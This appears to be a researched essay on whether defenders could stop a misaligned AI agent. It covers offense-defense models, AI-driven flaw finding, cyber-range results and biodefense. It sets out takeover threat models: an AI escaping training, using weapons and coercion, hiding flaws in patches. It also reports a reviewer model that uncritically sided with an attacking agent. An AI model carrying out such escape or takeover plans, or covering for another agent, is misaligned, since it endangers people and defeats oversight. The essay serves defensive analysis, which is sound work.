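A prepared world might run millions of defending systems on only five companies' models. In the simple calculation, if each model had a 5 percent chance of exposing a plot, the plot would stay secret 77 percent of the time, however many copies people ran. Reducing that to below 10 percent would take 45 independent models, or five models that each had about a 37 percent chance of exposing the plot. Training models to report what they detect may be easier than starting 40 more AI companies.

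People also have to be able to trust the reports. The investigators of the July attack had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without question. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a more reliable reviewer, provided that it did not have the same tendency to side with the agent.

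## Whether attack or defense gains more from advanced AI

Even if the AI systems defending people stay loyal and run on most of the world's hardware, they could still lose if attacks are cheap enough relative to defense. In the earlier example, people with nine times the attacker's resources could afford to spend three dollars to stop each dollar of attack, but not twelve. AI will help both sides, so it could raise or lower the cost of stopping each dollar of attack.

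### Measuring the balance

Political scientists usually measure the balance between attack and defense in one of two ways. For wars of conquest, Stephen Van Evera suggests asking how likely an aggressor is to conquer a country with similar resources, or how large a resource advantage the aggressor needs for a given chance of success. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said nobody could measure the balance.

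Whether advanced AI favors attack or defense depends on what the attacker wants. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense. But *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) says that offense has often won historically, because defenders must protect many weak points and an attacker needs only one. Both could be right about different kinds of attack. An army that wants a city has to defeat its defenders and then hold the city against counterattack, while a saboteur who wants to black it out only has to break a few transformers. Takeover is a kind of conquest, since the agent has to win control and keep it, but killing everyone is closer to sabotage.

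Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that some other definitions implicitly assume an attacker needs the same ratio of attack to defense spending to win at any budget. If three million dollars of attack just beats one million of defense, then six million must just beat two million. The definition that Glaser and Kaufmann use lets the ratio change with the size of the defender's forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because better AI often works like a larger budget, letting both sides search more software for flaws and put more drones in the air.

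### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe first consider an invasion across a border with ten crossing points. No more than 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at any one of them, and the attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

If each side has 10,000 soldiers, the defender has 1,000 at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole army to one crossing, loses 2,000 soldiers, and gets 8,000 across. With 20,000 on each side, the attacker gets 12,000 across at two crossings. But with 50,000 on each side, the defender has 5,000 at every crossing, which is just enough to stop 10,000 attackers, so nobody gets across.

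Larger armies on both sides help the attacker while the defense has gaps, and help the defender once it can cover the whole border. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They think France had such a gap in 1940, when its fortifications covered only part of the frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the unfortified part. If both countries had spent twice as much, the French defense would plausibly have done better.

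Their second example is a search for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the two search independently, the attacker can expect to have this many:

A × (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens in a system with 100 flaws, where one unit of effort finds one flaw.

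| Flaws the defender repairs | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes equal effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw | Defender's effort per unit of that attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | No amount is enough | – |

The cost ratio in the last column changes greatly as the defender repairs more flaws. A defender who repairs half the flaws has spent 25 times as much as an attacker who can still expect to find a way in, while one who repairs 99 of them has spent about the same as the attacker. Defenders with nine times the attacker's resources therefore have a strong reason to repair well over 90 percent of the flaws, because the attacker can expect to find at least one until they do. An unfinished search could leave them worse off than before AI made searching cheap for everyone.

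The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that automated searching would clearly favor defenders if they could find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers create new ones. Defenders would also benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, since the defender would then repair the ones the attacker planned to use. But the model treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, whereas in practice many users install repairs late.

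### Missiles, drones and disease

Whether defense gains as both sides grow depends on whether defenders can cover every weak point, and on whether fully covering a weak point stops an attack there. Missile defense probably can't cover every weak point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. A missile survives both with probability 0.3², or 9 percent. If ten missiles face 20 interceptors, about one gets through. If both sides grow tenfold, about nine get through, so the attacker gains. A solid wall of interceptors would stop every missile, but the interceptors would get in one another's way long before the ship could launch that many.

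Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better. A drone can hover, coordinate closely with others, and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the air around the target it defends. They call this plausible but far from certain. Until swarms reach that size, larger ones would probably help attackers.

They leave pathogens to future work. Disease fits their model only in part, because the answer depends on whether defenders try to cover each pathogen or each route of infection. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each one, but they reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water and touch. Blocking a route can work against many pathogens at once.

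Disease also differs from an invasion because infections that get past the defenses can multiply. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent 60 percent of infections leave each case causing 1.2 more, and the outbreak keeps growing. Measures that prevent 70 percent leave each case causing 0.9 more, and the outbreak dies out. As with the border, a modest further investment can make a failing defense succeed. But an attacker could release a more contagious pathogen, and if each case caused ten more, defenders would have to prevent over 90 percent of infections. Even a defense that ends the outbreak comes too late to protect the people the attacker infects directly.

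### Layers, attempts and targets

Defenders can often make up for weak barriers by using several. Suppose that an attack on a water company has to get past a network filter, a program that watches for unusual behavior, and an operator who must approve dangerous commands, and that each one misses 10 percent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three.

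Now suppose that 1 percent of attacks exploit a flaw all three layers share, such as an administrator's account that can switch off the filter and the monitor and also approve commands. The share of attacks that get through is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is eleven times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same flaw would only reduce it to about 1.0 percent, so removing the shared account would help the company much more.

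Even an attack with a 0.1 percent chance of success is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If each one gave defenders a 1 percent chance of finding the attacker and stopping it for good, its chance of ever succeeding would be only about 9 percent. Catching intruders can therefore be as important as blocking them. A software agent is harder to stop for good than a human burglar, though, because it may have copies elsewhere.

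Defenders must also protect several vital domains. Suppose there are five, such as software, health, power, food and weapons, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of holding each one. If the outcomes are independent, their chance of holding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To raise this to 95 percent, they would need about a 99 percent chance in each.

In their post, otto.barten and Martin call the underlying point the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for takeover, then success in other domains doesn't save the defenders. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to say which domains meet the condition. They acknowledge that they don't know how strong an AI would have to be in any one domain, but suggest that the ability to make an extremely deadly biological weapon might be enough.

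Their other example shows how defenders can still benefit from layers of defense. An AI escapes from the system where its developer trains it, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again unless people obey. The AI has to succeed at all four steps, so if it had a 50 percent chance at each, its chance of completing the plan would be about 6 percent. Defenders need to stop only one step of each plan, but they have to do this for every plan that could work. Many victories in a single domain would also fall short of takeover. An agent that blacked out a continent would still have to stop people from restarting the grid and hunting for it.

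The post also estimates whether attack or defense now has the advantage in each domain. It gives no data or method for these estimates and calls them speculative. It also says that parts of it were written with AI.

| Domain | Estimated balance now | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Whether defenders detect new pathogens faster than attackers create them |
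| Software | Moderately favors offense | How fast attackers find new flaws and defenders adopt protection |
| Persuasion of the public | Unclear, perhaps favors offense | Whether true information spreads better than false |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Whether AI advisers can reliably detect manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on the circumstances | New weapons, sensor coverage, and the speed at which defenders buy equipment |
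| Competition for economic resources | Uncertain | How much an AI can gain illegally, and how large a share of the economy it needs |

If the first row is right and a biological attack is enough for takeover or extinction, strong defenses in the other five domains cannot make people safe. People would have to improve their defenses against disease first. But these judgments mostly concern today's defenses, and a prepared world would have changed several of them.

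### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

In a 2023 public debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that good people would use powerful good AIs to stop bad people's powerful bad AIs. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, objects that this fails if nobody knows how to build a powerful good AI. Drexler would answer that limited AI services can defend people without having good goals of their own.

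Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs) could fail to defend against bad ones. His reasons are that offense would have the advantage in many situations, that people wouldn't trust good AGIs enough to let them act, and that defenders would have limited resources. He also thinks people would have to stop others from building bad AGIs in the first place, which is much harder than resisting an attack.

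A careful defender can lose to a reckless attacker with the same abilities, because the defender needs time to decide whether to trust its AI. Suppose a company's AI reports that an unknown agent is preparing a pathogen, and recommends shutting down a foreign data center where the agent may be running. The directors cannot quickly check whether the report is true, and acting on it would probably be illegal and might start a war. They ask for more evidence, which is the caution people would normally want, but the agent can continue in the meantime without anyone's permission.

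Byrnes doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks some extreme measures might work, but that all of them are unlikely to happen. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI, rely on a friendly AGI that doesn't accept correction from them, or build an enormous defense system after a catastrophe had persuaded them to try. Relying on a friendly AGI would also fail to meet the goal of a prepared world, because people would have given up control to it.

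*Foom and Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why Byrnes expects a superintelligence to find so many openings. He uses Yudkowsky's term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has taken or closed off. They include chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people whom nobody has manipulated or protected from manipulation. A superintelligence might still find a great deal to exploit in a network where an ordinary criminal could find nothing more.

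Christiano has suggested that aligned AIs could use up these opportunities before an unaligned one arrives. Byrnes thinks they won't have time. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, not from language models. He thinks this AI will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps in a single training run, while the world is still much as it is today. If he is right, defenders will have no comparable AI when the attack comes, and they could lose even in domains that favor defense. His later argument is therefore mainly about how far ahead one agent could get, and it is much weaker if defenders already have systems nearly as capable as the attacker's.

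Seth Herd, commenting on the post by otto.barten and Martin, thinks defenses like theirs could give people months or years of extra safety against AIs of roughly human ability, but would not hold against one that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. The extra time would still be valuable if people used it to build something stronger.

### What defenders have on their side

Defenders start with most of the things an attacker needs. They own the data centers, factories and bank accounts, and they can search their own software for flaws using the source code and design documents. An attacker has to steal this information or work without it. Defenders can also put far more computing power into the search, which in the software model they need to do to eliminate the last flaws.

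Defenders can also cooperate openly. When a bank discovers a new kind of attack, it can warn every other bank the same day, and one fix can protect millions of customers. An attacker that uses a secret method risks revealing it, and must hide from the same companies and governments whose resources it wants. Defenders can lawfully obtain money, staff and help from the authorities, as otto.barten and Martin note, although they must obey laws that the attacker can break.

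How much these advantages help depends on whether defenders use them. A company that hides a break-in to protect its reputation gives up the benefit of open cooperation, and a hospital with 20-year-old equipment may know its exact weaknesses but be unable to afford repairs. The software model counts only the effort defenders make, not the chips they own.

Christiano noted that the attacker also depends on working infrastructure. An agent that wants to survive would have to either avoid the most destructive attacks or wait until it had enough robots to run the power stations and make replacement parts. Both options give people more time to find it.

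Byrnes doubts that this would protect people for long. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he says that AGIs could wipe out humanity and rebuild what they needed after very little preparation, especially if the world already had enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. He guesses that one such system could run on roughly one gaming graphics card. A commenter objected that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections. A model with that many parameters would need around 100 trillion bytes of memory, thousands of times more than such a card has. Brain connections and model parameters are only roughly comparable, but the objection shows how uncertain Byrnes's guess is.

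Chips alone also can't mine copper or repair an electrical transformer. The need for infrastructure should restrain an attacker most while people still do nearly all the physical work. This restraint will weaken as companies build more robots, even for peaceful purposes.

### Defensive acceleration

People can try to shift the balance toward defense. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack. These include filters that remove pathogens from indoor air and tools that help programmers write software without flaws.

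In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the idea to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and covers the planet with industry. He grants that people in 2025 are slow and many government services still use pen and paper, but he thinks the scenario lets only the attacker benefit from rapid progress. If the strongest AI could turn the world's fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in buildings by then. If technology advanced still faster, people might have tiny air filters inside their bodies, or a system that prepared their immune systems for each new pathogen as soon as someone discovered it.

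He also prefers defenses that make potential victims harder to hurt over those that hunt for attackers. He compares this to armoring sheep instead of hunting every wolf, in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. A worldwide system for finding and stopping attackers would alarm rival states, and a powerful AI that gained control of it could turn it against people. An air filter in a school threatens nobody, and an attacker gains little by controlling it.

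Buterin shows that the AI 2027 scenario treats the two sides unequally, but people who could install filters might not do so. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that people would build such defenses in advance, because they usually don't. After Covid-19, governments didn't even stop laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in protection. The second-strongest AI could design the filters in an afternoon, but someone would still have to pay for them and get permission to install them, and the owners of the strongest AI might object.

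Even widespread defenses might not give defense the overall advantage, because an attacker can choose a different target. In the earlier example, people have a 95 percent chance of holding each of five domains. If a new technology raises the chance in one domain to 99.9 percent, the chance of holding all five rises only from 77 to about 81 percent. An attacker that can tell which domains are weakest would avoid the strong one, so the improvement might not change the outcome.

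A defense can also make its owner more willing to attack. A government might hesitate to release a contagious pathogen because the pathogen would infect its own people, but it would have less to fear if it first vaccinated them or filtered all their air. Sharing the protection widely avoids much of this problem, because the intended victims would have it too.

Governments also compare the cost of defending themselves with the cost of attacking first. Suppose a country would have to spend $10 billion to protect its cities from a rival's missiles, but could destroy the missiles before launch for $2 billion. Even if new technology halved the cost of protection, striking first would still be cheaper. People might face the same choice with a dangerous AI agent, since shutting it down early could cost far less than defending every city against it.

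*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* suggests that partial progress toward defense could leave states worse off. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to buy many weapons to deter an attack and any war that breaks out is large. When offense has a very strong advantage, war is more likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

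States that began with a very strong offensive advantage might therefore have to go through a worse period before reaching safety. This argument applies better to rivalry between governments than to takeover. A short war may be less harmful than a long one if both states survive it, but people would have no chance to recover from a short war that an unaligned agent won.

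## Defending software and networks

Drexler's hopes for defense are most concrete in software. He wrote in 2019 that practical operating systems can already give guarantees that are "mathematically provable, hence unhackable", and cited seL4 as an example. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program can do with the computer's memory and processor. If intruders take over a web browser that runs on seL4, the kernel should stop them from reading the memory of a banking program on the same computer.

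Superintelligence would not help an attacker exploit a kernel that has no flaws. But very little software has been proven free of flaws, so defenders also have to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

### How a proof works

Engineers can use a method called formal verification to prove that software meets a requirement, such as a hospital's requirement that a pump never give a patient more than 10 milligrams of a drug in any hour.

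The engineers start with a specification, which states the requirement exactly. If T is the amount the patient has received in the past hour, the specification is that T ≤ 10 at every moment. They then write code that gives a dose d only if T + d ≤ 10.

The proof shows that the code can never break this rule. T starts at 0, so the rule holds at the beginning. The code gives a dose d only after checking that T + d is no more than 10. Between doses, T can only fall, as earlier doses drop out of the past hour. So T never exceeds 10, whatever buttons people press and in whatever order, while testing could cover only some of those orders.

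Finally, a program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. This makes formal verification especially useful when people can't trust their AI systems. Even if an unaligned AI wrote both the code and the proof, people could rely on the result if they understood the specification and the checker worked correctly. This would give people in Drexler's design contest a sound way to check at least one kind of design.

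### What a proof leaves out

"Unhackable" is too strong, because a proof covers only what is in the specification and assumes that everything else works. The pump could still harm a patient or reveal private information in several ways:

- The specification could be wrong. Ten milligrams an hour may be safe for an adult but not for a child.
- The hardware could fail. A faulty memory chip might reset T to zero.
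- An outsider could use a side channel, which is a physical trace of a computation such as its timing or power use, to learn when the patient receives a dose.
- Another program, which has no proof, could send the pump the wrong patient's prescription.
- Someone with permission to change the limit could make a mistake, take a bribe or fall for a trick.

seL4 has the same limits. It enforces whatever permissions its owner sets, so if the owner mistakenly gives the browser access to the banking program's memory, the kernel will correctly allow it.

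The tools that engineers rely on can also have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes new bugs in the compiler for the Rust programming language and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. It also describes a bug in Caliptra, a chip component that should let a computer start only with approved firmware. That bug could have let the computer run unverified firmware. A proof about a program's source code doesn't help if the compiler translates the code wrongly or the chip runs something else.

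### What proofs cost

The team that built the seL4 kernel reported in 2009 that it had proved about 8,700 lines of code correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and methods. Excluding those 9, the team verified about 800 lines of code per person-year. At that rate, a proof for the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines, would take about 50,000 person-years. It would probably take longer, because a large program has more parts that can interfere with one another, and programmers change Linux every day.

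If AI did 99 percent of this work, 500 person-years would remain, which a large company could staff. But someone would still have to write down what 40 million lines of code are meant to do.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that working out what rules a program should follow could be harder than checking its code against them. Its model Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke such a rule. One method was to attempt an informal proof that the code was correct. The model found all 21 bugs when the researchers told it the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. The experiment did not test whether AI could write a long proof that a checker would accept, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of another seL4.

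### Finding flaws before attackers do

When Mythos 5 didn't know the rules, it did better by reviewing the code than by attempting a proof. Its review found 11 of the 21 bugs. Models have improved quickly at finding these bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found five.

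In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners.

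By October the total was far higher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners had confirmed at least 129,000 flaws in their systems between April and July, and that Anthropic had found another 5,500 in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey.

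Searching for vulnerabilities also takes less labor than it used to. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days. The firm says a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

Repairs are much further behind. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 flaws. If each patch repairs one flaw, about 7 percent of the flaws have been repaired. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders with nine times the attacker's resources need to repair well over 90 percent.

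The table shows where the process of fixing flaws in open-source software is delayed. It combines a May count by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, with figures from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
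| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

From early September to early November, the number of patched flaws rose by 208 and the number of possible flaws by nearly 12,000. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the flaws they already know about. Patching may speed up, since many of the reports are recent.

Some security researchers think the program has achieved less than its totals suggest. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 repairs in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, and it is unclear why this differs from the dashboard. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also describes unreviewed reports that Anthropic's newer scanning service sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers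 decided that 19 of the 34 published reports weren't security flaws and that six were minor, and they had yet to assess the other nine.

Claude also overrates the danger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of one set of flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. If the maintainers are right, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but they must spend time finding out which reports matter. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Either most of these flaws were of little use to attackers, or they were fixed in time.

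### The slowest step

After someone finds a flaw, people have to confirm it is real, report it, write and test a patch, release the patch, and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic says human review limits how many open-source flaws it can report. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

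Repairs go much faster when one organization owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Companies that used Anthropic's scanning tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

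AI could write more of the patches, but a model could hide a new flaw in one to help an attacker. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a service in which a person must approve every patch. That protects users but limits how fast patching can go.

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it. If half of the remaining unpatched machines install the fix every 10 days, about 12 percent are still exposed after 30 days. If that takes 60 days instead, about 71 percent are still exposed after 30 days. Slow installation therefore leaves an attacker far more targets, even when the patch is equally good.

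Developers will soon have less time to fix serious flaws before they become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic will publish serious flaws reported from January 2027 after 30 days instead of 90. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, will make the same change in stages by January 2028. Anthropic argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it secret protects users for less time.

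Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, instead of 45. In the slower example, 71 percent of machines would still be exposed after 30 days, compared with 59 percent after 45. But attackers can often work out a flaw from the patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so the longer wait would protect fewer people than these figures suggest.

For open-source software, review and repair currently seem to be the slowest steps. For medical and industrial equipment, installing fixes is probably already slower, and installation will become the main delay for other software too as AI does more of the review and repair. Some companies are adapting. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Oracle, which makes business software, has moved to a monthly schedule for urgent security patches.

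### What AI attackers can do to a network

An attacker usually needs more than one flaw, because it has to get into a network, move between machines and gain control of an important one. AISI tests this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that people take around 20 hours to complete it, and that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April 2026. GPT-5.5 later completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

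In May, AISI said its estimates of hacking ability were consistent with METR's finding that AI's ability in software engineering had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, a rate of about sevenfold a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* also reports AISI's warning that no single benchmark result measures ability precisely. With more computation, the models would succeed too often for AISI to estimate a doubling time reliably.

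AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

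The attacks were cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The range's builders had misconfigured a router, which gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. That is a flaw in the test, but real companies make such mistakes too, and a proof about an operating system would not prevent them.

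Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security staff and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an attack. A range without active defenders doesn't measure how well a defended network would resist an attack. Suppose defenders had a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder in each hour. The intruder would have about a 20 percent chance of staying hidden for 15.4 hours (0.9^15.4), and about a 1 percent chance of staying hidden for 42.6 hours. Faster models would therefore be harder to catch even if they were no better at hiding. At $168 a run, an attacker can also afford to try many companies.

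The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a "major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but cautioned that the test doesn't show AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. However, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

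AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which make a large difference for now. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attacks, and the version with ordinary safeguards blocked every one at the first request. The version with safeguards set for approved attack testers completed 34 of the 50. Safeguards and restricted release give defenders some time. But AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, and if that gap holds, anyone may be able to run an attacker as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

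Layered defenses may not stop such an attacker either. Anthropic says an unreleased model combined four flaws to get through several of the Chrome browser's defenses in a laboratory test. The flaws now have patches, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test, according to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*.

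Defenders can use similar models on their own networks. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several of these models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones.

### What could be made secure, and how soon

Cloud services, browsers and phones could probably become much safer within months, because a few large companies write most of the code and can install updates on millions of machines. These companies can fix flaws quickly, even if they can't prevent them all. If a company can patch a flaw in two weeks and most users have the patch a week later, it can respond to a new kind of attack before a model four months behind the frontier can carry it out.

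Widely used open-source software will take longer. Maintainers need money and staff, and their repairs then have to reach every product that includes the code. Removing code can be quicker than repairing it, and deleting a feature nobody needs also removes its undiscovered flaws. The security researcher Halvar Flake calls reducing the attack surface, the parts of a program that an outsider can reach, "the one thing that reliably works". *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an effort to do this in 25 open-source projects, in which Claude flagged 493 issues.

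Proofs make the most sense for small programs that protect many others, such as kernels, encryption software and the programs that keep customers' data apart in a data center. With AI's help, developers might prove many of these correct within a few years. The larger programs around them would still have flaws, but an intruder who broke into one would have more trouble reaching the rest.

Small organizations may have access to the right tools but be unable to use them. Nouri (2025) argues in *To defend against malicious AI* that small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools, instructions and public support. A town's water company may have nobody who can judge an AI's security report, let alone repair the software.

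Some old systems can't be secured. The company that made a factory controller may no longer exist, or a hospital scanner may run on software that nobody can update. The NCSC advises organizations to address flaws within hours and to take offline any old system that they can't scan, patch or monitor properly. Where a machine has to stay connected, engineers could put a small, verified device in front of it that lets through only a few permitted commands. Otherwise they have to replace the machine, and replacing all such machines in a country could take years.

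Anthropic's new deadlines exempt software that is hard to update, including software that runs critical infrastructure. The company will instead agree on a schedule with each developer. This exception is sensible because publishing a flaw before anyone can repair it would mainly help attackers. But power stations and water systems could remain vulnerable long after phones and browsers are secure, and an agent that wanted to harm people would have good reason to attack this infrastructure first.

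## Protecting people and physical infrastructure

Death is permanent, whereas a power company can replace a hacked computer and restore its data from a backup. People also need air, water and food, which a software agent does not. They can live for only minutes without air, days without water and weeks without food, and they need trustworthy information to protect their supplies of all three. Christiano counted this fragility among the ways people could fail to match an AI's strategies. Disease is the clearest example because it could kill the people in a city while leaving its data centers and power lines intact.

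### Breaking the chain of infection

Defenders can interrupt an engineered outbreak at several points, starting before anyone has made the pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to do this, has said its members hold about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. The share of attackers stopped would be smaller, because a determined one would look for a supplier that doesn't check. Screening therefore works much better if governments require it of every supplier. It is also weaker against an unknown pathogen, because the list contains no sequence that matches it.

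If a pathogen does get out, defenders need to notice it early. Buterin points out that PCR, a standard laboratory test, can't find a new virus because it works by copying known sequences. Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or air, so analysts could spot an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common each week. If infections double every three days, a system that detects the outbreak when 0.1 percent of a city is infected, instead of 1 percent, gives about ten days' more warning. But if the laboratory takes a week to report, infections will grow fivefold in that time.

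Masks and respirators filter particles regardless of what the particles contain, so they work on unknown pathogens as well as known ones. An N95 respirator has to stop at least 95 percent of the particles in a standard test. The benefit to a population depends on how many people wear one. In Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) gave villagers free cloth or surgical masks and encouraged people to wear them. The share of people wearing masks properly rose from 13 to 42 percent, and the share who had both Covid symptoms and antibodies fell by about 9 percent. Respirators fit better and would protect their wearers more. If a reusable respirator costs $30, supplying 50 million essential workers would cost a country $1.5 billion.

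Cleaner indoor air protects people without their having to remember anything, but only in places where the air is treated. Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that five lamps emitting far-UVC, a kind of germ-killing ultraviolet light, reduced the amount in the air by 98 percent. The experiment did not measure illness. When Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet light in Australian care homes, it did not significantly reduce respiratory infections in their main comparison.

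Vaccines are the last defense to become available, because designers need to know the pathogen before they can start. Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first emergency approvals in Britain and the United States. Even a hundred days could be too slow. If infections doubled every three days, a single infection could in principle become more than eight billion in that time. A real outbreak would slow as it ran out of people to infect, but other defenses would still have to protect people until the vaccine arrived.

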